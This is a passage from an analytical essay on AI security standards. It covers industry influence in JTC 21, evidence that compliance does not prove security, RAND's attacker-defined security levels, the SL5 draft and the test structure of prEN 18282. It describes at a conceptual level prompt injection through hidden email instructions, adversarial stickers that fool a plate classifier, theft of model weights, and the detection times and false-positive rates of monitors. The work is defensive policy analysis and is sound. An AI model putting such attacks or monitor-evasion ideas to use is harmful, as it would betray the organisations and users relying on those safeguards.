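The European Commission, replying to the Ombudsman's inquiry, cited a different result from a questionnaire that JTC 21's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025, in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two figures need not conflict, because a questionnaire covers only the people who answer it, and a consultant might well describe himself as independent. Outsiders cannot resolve this from the official list, which names the national body that appointed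 each expert but not their employer. The campaign group wanted consultants to declare their clients as well.

A headcount would in any case miss differences in time and skill. One interviewee in Roberts and Ziosi's study contrasted well-paid Big Tech representatives working 80 hours a week with civil-society experts who struggle to find five. ITU repeats the 80-hour figure, but this interviewee is its only source. Other interviewees said a multinational can multiply its influence because each country has one vote in ISO/IEC. A company with staff in ten countries can place experts on ten national committees and try to shape ten votes. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries, but members from the Global South often abstain.

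The Commission defends industry's central role, arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Small firms' and consumers' organisations also have more of a presence than the critics' figures suggest. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help to pay for this. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average, and ETUC €366,000, for work on all kinds of standards. Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21's work but do not draft anything.

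In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration but called for more openness. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. This finding answers the complaint about the Commission's conduct, but it does not show how much large firms influence the text of the standards.

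Companies have a conflict of interest over security tests, since each gains from a test that its own product already passes. But they also hold much of the evidence about real attacks, so a committee would know less without them. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the formal standards bodies and preferred faster-moving groups. A committee can therefore give large technology firms too much influence and still lack expertise on the newest models.

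Karen Yeung and co-author Shaw argue that the European Commission, rather than the standards bodies, should take charge of politically contentious digital standards by issuing "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act allows for these, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Common specifications would reduce companies' control over the final text, though the Commission would still need technical expertise, which it has described as scarce.

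### Principles that can fail

Defenders of formal standards can answer the complaint about speed by arguing that general principles go out of date slowly. Roberts and Ziosi favour standards for processes and management partly because such standards adapt better to new technology. Least privilege, the rule on permissions in EN 304 223, still applied when chatbots arrived and will probably apply to the systems that succeed them.

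Critics answer that a principle can also last because it is too vague for anyone to break. A standard might require "appropriate" testing against prompt injection. A developer that sent its assistant 20 hostile emails could claim compliance, and so could one that sent 20,000. An auditor who wanted to fail the first developer would need a definition of "appropriate" from outside the standard. Customers get no assurance from a pass if no developer can fail.

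The Commission largely shares this concern. Under its checklist, harmonised standards should have clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and reproducible tests that can show compliance objectively. When it reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025, one of the main problems it found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. So the EU is asking formal standards bodies for the kind of detail that Roberts and Ziosi think those bodies are badly placed to produce.

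A general rule can be precise enough to audit. For example, a rule that a system may have only the permissions its task requires covers every kind of system, and an auditor can fail an assistant that only drafts replies but can delete mail. Standards writers can produce similar rules for access, patching and record-keeping, and these should last for years. Writing one for a model's resistance to manipulation is much harder, because a rule that a developer could clearly fail would probably have to name particular tests, and those go out of date.

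The standard could require a pass mark on a test suite that another organisation keeps current, so that the tests could change every few months while the standard stayed the same. But whoever maintained the suite would in practice decide how secure a system had to be, without the national votes and public enquiry behind a formal standard. If AI developers ran the organisation, they would be setting the tests for their own products. A government AI institute would have less of a conflict of interest, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the institutes' relationships with the formal standards bodies appeared weak.

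## The case that compliance does not show a system is secure

Suppose an auditor confirms that an email assistant can save drafts but cannot send them. The customer now knows something definite about the assistant, but not whether a hidden instruction could make it copy a confidential message into a draft that a busy employee then sends. Sceptics think a gap of this sort remains however well a committee writes the standard. Their argument runs as follows:

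1. A standard lists measures that its drafters expected to help against the attacks they had in mind.
2. An auditor confirms that a company has those measures, often by reading the company's own documents.
3. An attack fails only if the measures stop that particular attack on that particular system.
4. Writing the list does not show that they would, because the drafters never saw the system. The audit does not show it either, because the auditor looked for the measures and did not try to get past them.

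So a company can comply fully and still be easy to attack. The argument shows only that compliance does not prove security. Finding out whether compliance makes attacks less likely to succeed requires breach records. Step 4 is weaker for a standard that requires attack tests, but only for the attacks that the testers try.

*Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* calls for backing a claim about software with both evidence and an argument that explains how the evidence supports the claim and what the argument assumes. A certificate is evidence that security measures exist, but the buyer usually has to supply the argument that those measures would stop an attacker.

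The same thing can happen inside a company. ISACA's *The Security Metrics That Lie*, a post from a professional association for IT auditors, argues that security reports count activity, such as policies adopted and controls installed, while AI adds risks that the reports miss. A company might patch 98% of the machines on its list while its staff paste customer data into a chatbot that is not on the list.

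### Rules that organisations followed perfectly

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from outside AI. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three sets of American security rules line by line: IRS Publication 1075, which protects tax data; PCI DSS, which covers payment cards; and NERC CIP 007-6, which is part of the security rules for the power grid. They assumed that an organisation followed every rule to the letter and did nothing else, then looked for what could still go wrong. At least three researchers read each document, and they dropped any issue they disagreed on.

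The researchers found 148 issues and asked four compliance experts about 49 of them. "Confirmed" means that an expert had seen the problem or its consequences in practice, and "plausible" means that the problem could arise elsewhere.

| Rules | Controls | Issues | Sample for experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax data | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
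| Power grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Many of the issues were gaps in the standards. The tax rules described how to restore a system from a backup after a break-in but did not require technicians to check the backup, so they could restore the intruder's access too. The card standard required penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, but set no deadline for fixing what they found, just as the British Code sets none for patches. The grid standard required operators to keep activity logs for 90 days, although skilled intruders can stay in a network for years.

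Other rules and their penalties could leave an organisation less secure than it would otherwise have been, which is more than the sceptics need to show. The tax rules required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Under the card standard, assessors carried out certain extra checks only at companies that had optional monitoring tools, so a company worried about fines had a reason not to install the tools. The grid regulator could fine operators for weaknesses they had found and reported themselves.

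Experts confirmed 36 issues, about three quarters of those they reviewed, but that share may not hold for all 148, because the sample favoured the most serious issues and only one or two experts judged each set of rules. The grid expert, who confirmed just one issue, had helped to write the grid standards and so had a reason to defend them. But this expert also pointed out that other grid standards, which the researchers had deliberately left out, fill some of the gaps. Stevens and colleagues considered the grid standard the strongest of the three, partly because it had the fewest issues. Per 100 controls, though, it had about 27 issues, much the same as the tax rules (26) and far more than the card standard (5).

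It is also unusual for organisations to do only what the rules require. The two experts on the tax rules, officials at New York City's cyber command, rejected two issues because the city already did more than the rules required, such as encrypting whole tax records. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) examined such extra measures and surveyed 40 security professionals in six essential-service sectors. A compliant organisation may therefore be secure for reasons that have little to do with the standard. However, the grid expert had audited facilities that did only the minimum.

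Auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with the payment card security standard in September 2013, and it suffered a large breach that November. The case shows that a certified company can still be breached, but not how often this happens.

### Scoring three AI documents

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to AI and added numerical scores. It examined the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, a US government agency that publishes technical guidance; the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator; and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI.

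None of these is a security standard in the strict sense. The NIST framework covers AI risks of every kind, the toolkit covers personal data, and ALTAI covers ethics. None went through a ballot at a body such as ISO or ETSI. The paper accepts that the toolkit and ALTAI were never meant as strict security controls, but it audits them because many organisations use them as security guides.

Five researchers read the documents independently. They found 136 "security concerns", which they defined as recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation implemented them as written. Four experts then judged a subset, mostly the more serious ones, and a concern was kept if at least three of them accepted it. The paper describes all four as industry experts, but its table lists one as an academic.

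The auditors gave each concern a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4. Multiplying the two gives a risk score, so a likely event (4) with critical consequences (3) scores 12. They also sorted the concerns by cause: weak data protection, controls that nobody could enforce, processes with missing steps, and ambiguous wording. Four indices follow from this:

- The Risk Severity Index is the average risk score.
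- The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is the share of the total risk score that comes from one cause.
- The Attack Vector Potential Index multiplies each cause's share of the concerns by its share of the total risk score, and adds up the results.
- The Compliance-Security Gap Percentage is the number of high and extremely high concerns divided by the number of all concerns.

| Document | Concerns | Risk Severity Index | Attack Vector Potential Index | Compliance-Security Gap |
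|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 10.54 | 0.29 | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 0.30 | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 0.51 | 75.00% |

Madhavan and colleagues conclude from ALTAI's index of 0.51 that it is the most exposed to attack, but the calculation does not support this. Of ALTAI's 28 concerns, 19 were about processes with missing steps, 5 about ambiguous wording and 4 about data protection, which gives shares of 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. If every concern had the same risk score, high or low, each cause's share of the risk would equal its share of the concerns, and the index would be 0.68² + 0.18² + 0.14² = 0.51.

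That matches the published figure, even though this version leaves out the auditors' judgments of probability and severity. The same shortcut reproduces the published 0.30 for the toolkit and 0.29 for the NIST framework. In practice, the index measures how much the concerns cluster under one cause. A document with a single trivial concern would score 1, the maximum, while one with 400 severe concerns spread evenly over the four causes could score 0.25.

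The average Root Cause Vulnerability Score has a similar problem. The shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. ALTAI's average is 0.33 only because its concerns had three causes instead of four, but the paper presents it as a sign of poorly defined processes.

The gap percentage in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* is the share of all concerns that the auditors rated high or extremely high, because the formula counts every such concern as "unaddressed". The abstract, however, says that 80% of the toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved. The toolkit had 3 extremely high and 16 high concerns out of 30, which is 63% rather than 80%. The discrepancy may arise because the formula counts likely events of moderate severity as high, while the risk matrix in the appendix rates them medium. Elsewhere the paper gives the NIST framework's gap as 56.41%,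 and ALTAI's attack index as 4.23, although that index cannot exceed 1.

Even if the arithmetic were correct, the scores would measure the auditors' judgement. Nobody attacked a system or compared the scores with breach records. The researchers agreed closely on what counted as a concern (0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but people with similar training can all make the same mistake. The researchers also took a broad view of security. Their examples include the algorithm that predicted British students' exam grades in 2020 and a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving car, neither of which was an attack.

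The audit's close reading is more useful than its scores. The NIST text refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. The toolkit suggests that organisations map how data moves through their systems but does not require it, and ALTAI calls for "state-of-the-art" data protection without saying what that is. An organisation could claim to follow any of these while doing very little. The audit ended in May 2024, before EN 304 223 and ISO/IEC 27090 came out, so it cannot show whether texts written for security do better. But one principle in EN 304 223 calls for "appropriate" testing, which is similarly vague.

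### What practitioners say about certificates

McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals for an hour each about trustworthy AI, including security. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, and all were based in Ireland or the UK. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity and three in data analytics. The others had jobs such as marketing, customer support and product design, and none of the 15 was a machine-learning engineer. Their employers ranged from a firm with at most 50 staff to companies with more than 100,000.

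One participant said that current ISO standards are not good enough for AI because they "don't assess anything in a mathematically proven way". Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. Mathematicians can prove narrow properties of some models, but nobody can prove that an assistant will resist every email an attacker might write. Requiring certificates to rest on measurements is easier to defend, and two other participants wanted certificates with quantitative validation.

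The same participant objected that ISO/IEC 27001 assesses a company at one point in time and does not address threats specific to AI. The guidance in ISO/IEC 27090 has since partly addressed the second objection. The first applies more to the audit than to the standard, since research cited by McCormack and colleagues describes ISO/IEC 27001 as requiring continuous monitoring. But the certificate a customer sees reflects what an auditor found during a visit, and security may slip after the auditor leaves. A card-industry assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often delay repairs, then assign one or two people full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

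Another participant worked for a supplier that could test its own security but not that of the data centres it depended on. Even after visiting a data centre and examining its systems, the supplier had to take the data centre's security on trust, so it could not assure clients that its AI systems were secure. Ten of the 15 participants described having to rely on blind faith in other companies' compliance.

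This weakens the baseline view's claim that a shared minimum leaves a bank with less to check. The bank saves work only if its suppliers' certificates contain the information it needs, and uncertainty grows with each company in the supply chain. If a supplier is 90% confident in its own security and in that of each of three vendors, it can be only about 66% confident that all four are secure, assuming their weaknesses are unrelated.

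Participants also described incentives to pass audits by any means. Some companies tied bonuses to certification, and some auditors discussed their findings with the company before writing the official report. Two participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off. If such pressure is common, it undermines even the modest claim that the measures exist, but the accounts of two people from the researchers' own networks are not enough to show that it is.

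Three participants, however, found existing security measures sufficient for at least part of their AI systems. One was a cybersecurity analyst, and the other two had non-technical jobs.

### What a certificate can tell a buyer

Defenders reply that management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 were never presented as proof that a product is secure. NIST likewise insists that compliance programmes were never meant to serve as audit checklists. Practitioners quoted in *Does IT compliance mean good cybersecurity?* (Lynch, 2018) accepted that compliance is not security but valued the frameworks as a start. One of them, Dan Medina of the security company Glasswall Solutions, criticised anyone still working from the checklists.

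If no test can settle whether a product is secure, evidence about how the company works is worth having. Schneier's *On AI Security* recommends a report which argues that benchmarks cannot measure how secure an AI system is. The report says that over 30 years, software security moved from attacking finished programs towards standards for how companies build them.

The defenders are right about what these standards promise, and a certificate can be informative without being proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all vendors are secure enough to withstand a competent attacker, and that 90% of the secure vendors and 60% of the insecure ones would pass an audit. A vendor that passed would then have a 60% chance of being secure, up from 50%, and a vendor that failed would have a 20% chance. Failing an audit can therefore be stronger evidence than passing one. Easy audits are a problem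 because they make a certificate less informative. If 85% of the insecure vendors could pass, a certificate would raise the chance only from 50% to 51%.

The reply is much weaker when a buyer already treats the certificate as proof, and buyers are to some extent encouraged to do so. Stevens and colleagues report that organisations often confuse high audit scores with strong security, and that Amazon marketed cloud servers compliant with the tax rules to customers who wanted a ready-made solution. All four of their experts had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, whatever the drafters intended.

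Legislators rely on compliance too. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement suitable controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. This use of compliance is easier to justify, because the legal question is whether a company took reasonable care, and a careful company can still suffer a breach. But reasonable care does not establish that an email assistant won't leak messages, which is what a buyer wants to know.

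Standards bodies cannot control how every seller uses a certificate, but they can write standards in a way that discourages people from reading it as proof of security. prEN 18282 helps by stating that it does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, while ETSI's talk of "full confidence" encourages the misreading. Stevens and colleagues advise drafters to assume that auditors will treat the text as a checklist, and to make each line concrete enough that following it gives real protection.

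Drafters also need to hear about flaws in their rules, but none of the three sets of rules had a procedure for reporting them. The researchers reached the payment card council through a member organisation, and the next version of the card standard extended its rules to a company's whole network, as the researchers had recommended. They also tried to contact the tax agency nine times in three months but received only automated replies.

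## The case for stricter standards aimed at the strongest attackers

A concrete, checkable rule can still require too little. A company could encrypt its model's files and log every access, and an auditor could confirm both, but a foreign intelligence service might still steal the model by bribing an administrator. Some security specialists therefore think baseline standards are too weak for the most valuable AI systems. They want standards that specify the attacker a system must withstand and set requirements that an auditor can measure.

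Advocates of stricter standards worry most about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and without paying to train it. A baseline standard has to suit small vendors as well as the developers of models worth stealing, so it cannot require protections that only a few of them need.

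### Five levels defined by the attacker

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, proposed the scheme that later work builds on. Its report on the theft of model weights cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both are now old models. RAND divides attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each class as whatever it takes to stop attackers in that class.

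| Level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those powers |

To decide what each level needs, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people from leading AI companies. It listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover of the building. Experts rated the feasibility of each method for each class of attacker on a scale from 1 to 5. If a method scored above 1 for a class, RAND included the defence against it in that class's level. Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. People writing a standard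 with criminals in mind would have little reason to cover those eight.

The estimates are weakest for SL4 and SL5, the scheme's most ambitious levels. Experts agreed much less about the two strongest classes of attacker than about the three weaker ones, and they disagreed especially about attacks that read a computer's stray electromagnetic signals. RAND thinks it may have underestimated the strongest attackers, because most state operations never become public. That is plausible, but the same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the judgements behind SL4 and SL5.

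The levels also cover only weight theft. RAND left out data poisoning and most prompt injection, so a developer could reach SL5 and still sell an email assistant that follows instructions hidden in an email. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the approach to research know-how, which is harder to protect because an employee can reveal some of it in a short conversation.

### How experts ranked standards, audits and red teaming

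In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked experts what the field should do first. The paper comes from the AI security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations. Its summary refers to more than 20 leaders and experts, who contributed in different ways. Five of the 30 people invited to early interviews took part. Fourteen people attended a workshop, seven of them from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Another seven estimated how much effort each project would take.

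The early interviews helped to produce a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68 after the workshop. Workshop participants rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4, and took the average. They then calculated cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

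The last term assumes that a new project would contribute an equal share alongside those already under way.

| Project | Importance score | Published rank for importance | Cost-effectiveness score | Published rank for cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 7 | 1.74 | Omitted |
| AI security standards | 32.50 | Outside the top ten | 0.54 | 7 |
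| Specifications for top-tier red teaming | 18.00 | Outside the top ten | 1.27 | 2 |

Audit protocols had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score, but the published ranking omits them. Red teaming scored well on cost-effectiveness despite its modest importance because the formula divides importance by a figure based on effort and existing work, which was about 14 for red teaming and about 60 for standards.

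Small differences in rank mean little here. Four 5s, five 4s and five 3s from fourteen raters would give standards exactly their score of 32.50. Changing one of those 4s to a 5 would raise the score to about 38.9, enough for sixth place in importance. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups and the stretched scale make the results sensitive to individual ratings.

The experts also ranked only the projects, not the recommendations, which individual specialists wrote afterward using their own knowledge as well as the workshop. So the ranking shows some support for work on standards, but not that the 14 participants agreed on what the standards should contain.

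### Requirements an auditor can measure

Gekker and colleagues recommend that standards require measurable properties for encryption, access control and network separation, instead of vague duties to "adequately protect" weights. They also recommend that monitoring standards state how quickly a monitor must detect an attack, what share of harmless events may set it off (the false-positive rate) and how much of the system it must cover.

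Suppose a model takes up one terabyte and a thief controls a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. Copying the model would take about 13 minutes. A monitor that raises the alarm after an hour would satisfy a duty to "monitor for theft", but the thief would already have the whole model. If the standard required an alarm within five minutes, an auditor could stage a transfer and time the response.

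A developer could meet that limit by making the monitor flag almost everything, so the false-positive rate matters. With 100,000 legitimate transfers a day, a rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms, and staff would soon stop looking at them. Coverage matters because a thief will prefer an unmonitored route.

A limit like this also partly addresses the complaint that detailed standards go out of date. The five-minute figure is based on the size of the model and the speed of the link, not the wording of a particular attack, so the committee would have to revise it when the size or speed changes, but not for every new attack. Gekker and colleagues want regular revision in any case.

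The same approach applies to red teaming. A specification would state the testers' expertise, budget, time and starting access. Otherwise, a company could hire weak testers, forbid their best methods and report that nobody got in. The specification could also set deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, and require another test afterwards. Gekker and colleagues accept that organisations may reject rules that are too rigid, and respondents to the British consultation had already made that complaint about much milder red-teaming provisions.

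Irregular sells red teaming, security assessments and audits to AI laboratories and governments. According to the paper's disclosure statement, the recommendations on standards, audits and red teaming match those services and could expand the market for them. Two authors co-founded the company and hold equity in it, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop.

RAND tried to offset this with independent peer review. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and they read the full disclosure before they began. RAND asked them whether the methods could systematically favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This goes further than disclosure alone, but the statement does not include their answers. A review of the finished paper also could not show which projects a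 team with no services to sell would have listed. The conflict of interest is a better reason to doubt the ranking than to doubt the argument for measurable rules, which readers can check.

### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to write requirements for the top level. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that brings together AI companies and security specialists, produced it as a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. No recognised standards body has approved it, so despite its name it is closer to a technical specification.

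The assumed attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. It can take years, spend up to $1 billion and use a state's infrastructure. It may bribe staff, tamper with hardware before delivery or break into the building. The standards are meant mainly for laboratories close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want.

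The draft builds on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, many of which leave blanks for each organisation to fill in. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's text, fill in some of the blanks and add guidance. The draft's controls fall into ten families, including access control, personnel security and supply chain risk. A separate chapter covers buildings and borrows from US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. This first version includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip designs.

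One requirement limits how fast data can leave a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network that holds the weights and runs only approved, signed code. Hardware has to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder takes over the software undetected. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take more than six years. The connection could still carry the model's answers, at over 1,000 words a second.

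These figures are illustrative, because the draft lets each organisation set its own limit and lists the right threshold as an open question. A cap that still allows some answers cannot fully prevent a thief from using them to copy the model.

Thiergart and colleagues also require every link between buildings to pass through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, whereas NIST's control calls for a diverse set of technologies in components that the organisation chooses. With two suppliers, a flaw or hidden backdoor in one company's device does not expose the traffic. But the draft defines different suppliers only as different companies, so both could have bought the same faulty chip, which would weaken the protection. The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand this attacker.

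About 100 people took part in the technical work, including security engineers from leading AI laboratories and government specialists. The contributors named in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. According to the draft, named contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

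Neither the draft nor the task force's page names a laboratory that has adopted the standard. That page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, reports that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5. MATS's researcher profile *Guy* reports that the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with those companies.

Full compliance may not be possible yet. The draft requires AI chips that can block the host computer from accessing their memory without relying on the host, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips need the host's processor to do this. The task force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

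### Model weights in the two standards

ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also covers model weights. A summary on the software-quality site arc42, *ETSI EN 304 223*, lists the confidentiality of weights among the qualities the standard requires. But each organisation evaluates its own threats, and the British Code on which the standard is based does not specify which attackers its measures, such as separate development environments, should stop.

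A developer that expects attacks from ordinary criminals might install strong logins and a monitor, while one that expects attacks from a foreign state would want much more protection. Both could meet the baseline, and a buyer who saw only their certificates could not tell which was better protected.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker who may have recruited an employee and learned to evade the monitor. The developer therefore needs a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, which would still work if both the employee and the monitor failed. An auditor can divide the size of the model by that limit to see whether theft would take days or years. The developer also needs two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, since one of them might be working for the attacker.

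Naming the attacker therefore gives each measure a purpose, so critics can argue about whether the measure achieves it. Naming the attacker does not prove that the system would survive such an attack. Thiergart and colleagues say only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" these operations.

A standard aimed at one attacker can also be of little use against another. The SL5 network has no outside connections, so an assistant that reads customers' incoming email could not run inside it. A bank buying that assistant would get more from EN 304 223 and its rule on permissions. The bank could still borrow the method by naming a much weaker attacker, such as an outsider who can email the assistant but has no account, and asking the seller for tests against that attacker.

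### Cost, speed and who can check

SL5 would be expensive because laboratories would need shielded buildings, special chips and staff vetting modelled on government clearances. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the total cost. Supporters reply that only a few developers hold models worth this much protection, and that a stolen model could harm the public as well as its owner. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme that would give the US the option of SL5 if it became strategically important. These are good reasons for governments to share the cost, but without an estimate nobody can say whether the measures are worth the cost.

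It could also slow research. Researchers could not write code and run it immediately inside a weight enclave, because all code must first pass testing and be cryptographically signed. Each enclave must be in one building, and according to the draft, training a model across several sites may become infeasible. Thiergart and colleagues respond that many experiments can run outside the enclaves, in confined parts of the wider SL5 network. That helps less with fine-tuning and research into a model's inner workings, which need direct access to the weights.

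If only one laboratory accepted these delays, it might fall behind its rivals. The task force therefore proposes preparing early and activating SL5 only when the danger justifies it. But a state could steal a model before the laboratory activates SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before SL5 is in place.

Interested parties wrote much of this literature, and many of them worked together. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and is also a co-author of *AI Security Priorities*. Two other Irregular co-authors of that paper are named as contributors to the SL5 draft. Agreement among the RAND report, *AI Security Priorities* and the SL5 draft is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

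Supporters can fairly reply that few people have experience defending against states, and that the AI companies whose staff contributed have a reason to resist excessive measures because they would have to pay for them. Still, although Thiergart and colleagues invite comments, the draft has not been through a public enquiry or a vote by national bodies.

The hardest objection to answer concerns verification. Under the draft, a laboratory's own security chief or site security manager certifies its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. Outside testers could help, but Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial red team can fully imitate the most capable states.

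They suggest giving testers what a state might have bought or stolen, such as an employee's password and knowledge of the internal code. They also want governments to run some tests themselves, using intelligence about real attackers. Starting the testers inside is a sensible way to test whether the weight enclave stays secure after a break-in, but it cannot reveal a way in that only the attacker knows. Anyone with access to the building can check that a link has two encryption devices, but judging whether a foreign state could defeat both takes knowledge that governments mostly keep secret.

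## Whether AI security requirements can be tested

ISO and IEC tell their standards committees to include only requirements that someone can verify. Their drafting rules, as reproduced online by Metanorma, a software project for publishing standards, ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong". A committee also may not specify how reliable a product must be unless a known test can check this in a reasonably short time.

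The rules for writing standards use a table to illustrate two kinds of requirement. A committee can require four wooden legs, which anyone can count, or it can require the table to pass a test of stability and strength. In AI security, a requirement to keep logs is like the first kind, and a requirement to resist prompt injection is like the second. But an attacker searches for the weakest point, unlike a weight placed on a table. Supporters of stricter standards need tests of resistance that account for this, and sceptics doubt that anyone can write them.

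### The steps in prEN 18282

According to its scope, prEN 18282, the draft European standard for high-risk AI systems, provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a security measure adequately achieves its goal. DIN sells the draft from €149.80. The free sample contains the contents list, the introduction and most of the definitions but stops before the requirements, so readers who have not bought the draft cannot see what the criteria are.

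The draft's contents list shows the order of the work. Suppose a camera system at a tunnel entrance lowers a barrier when it detects a lorry with dangerous-goods plates, and suppose the system counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, wants to protect it against adversarial examples. The steps below follow the draft's headings, but the tunnel details are invented.

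| Clause | Step | At the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | Where the cameras are, who can get near them and which parts of the system need protection |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities | A small change to an image can make the classifier miss a plate |
| 8 | Threats | A haulier who wants to avoid a detour puts a patterned sticker on the plate |
| 9 | Risks | How likely a missed tanker is, how bad a fire in the tunnel would be, and how much risk to accept |
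| 10 | Measures | Ways to stop the sticker from working, or to limit the harm if it works |
| 11 | Tests and acceptance criteria | Testers try stickers and compare the results with a limit |
| 12 | Documentation | A written record of every step |

Clause 10 divides the measures against adversarial examples into five types, and does the same for data poisoning, model poisoning, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model itself. At the tunnel, the provider might choose these:

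- **Prevent:** train the classifier on altered plates, so that fewer stickers fool it.
- **Detect:** raise an alarm when two cameras disagree about the same lorry.
- **Respond:** lower the barrier after an alarm and call an operator.
- **Resolve:** retrain the classifier on the sticker that worked and install the new version.
- **Control:** have staff check a share of all lorries by hand, so that a sticker nobody has noticed does not work indefinitely.

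CEN-CENELEC defines "detect" as identifying attacks or attempted attacks, and "control" as limiting, containing or managing their consequences over time. The sample ends before the other three definitions, so the examples for those terms use their ordinary meanings.

The division into types is useful because only the first measure depends on the classifier resisting the sticker. An auditor could check the alarm by covering one camera's view of a plate, without knowing anything about machine learning.

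### The tests and the pass mark

Clause 11 covers five kinds of test: resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality testing, attempts to exploit the model or algorithm, and red-team tests that combine methods. It also has a heading on "life cycle triggers", presumably events such as retraining that require new tests.

For adversarial testing, the headings cover choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. The last of these can greatly change the result. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between attackers who know everything about a model, those who see its scores for each possible answer, and those who see only the answer. A haulier at the tunnel sees only whether the barrier comes down and can try perhaps one sticker a day, but a haulier with a stolen copy of the model could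 try thousands on a computer before printing one. If the testers assume that nobody will steal the model, the classifier will look safer.

The draft's acceptance criteria seem to be short. They start on the same page as the clause on documentation, page 39, so the criteria for all kinds of high-risk system together take up less than a page. That leaves little room for pass marks suited to each kind, and providers will probably have to set many of their own. The draft also has no normative references, so it does not make any other standard's test methods compulsory.

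Some of the missing content may resemble public material. In *OWASP's role in standardization* (2025), van der Veer told the board of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, that its AI Exchange framework had gone into both ISO/IEC 27090 and the security standard for the AI Act. But the drafting team began its comprehensive rewrite after that message, so the framework may not match the May 2026 text.

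### No guarantees, and room for alternatives

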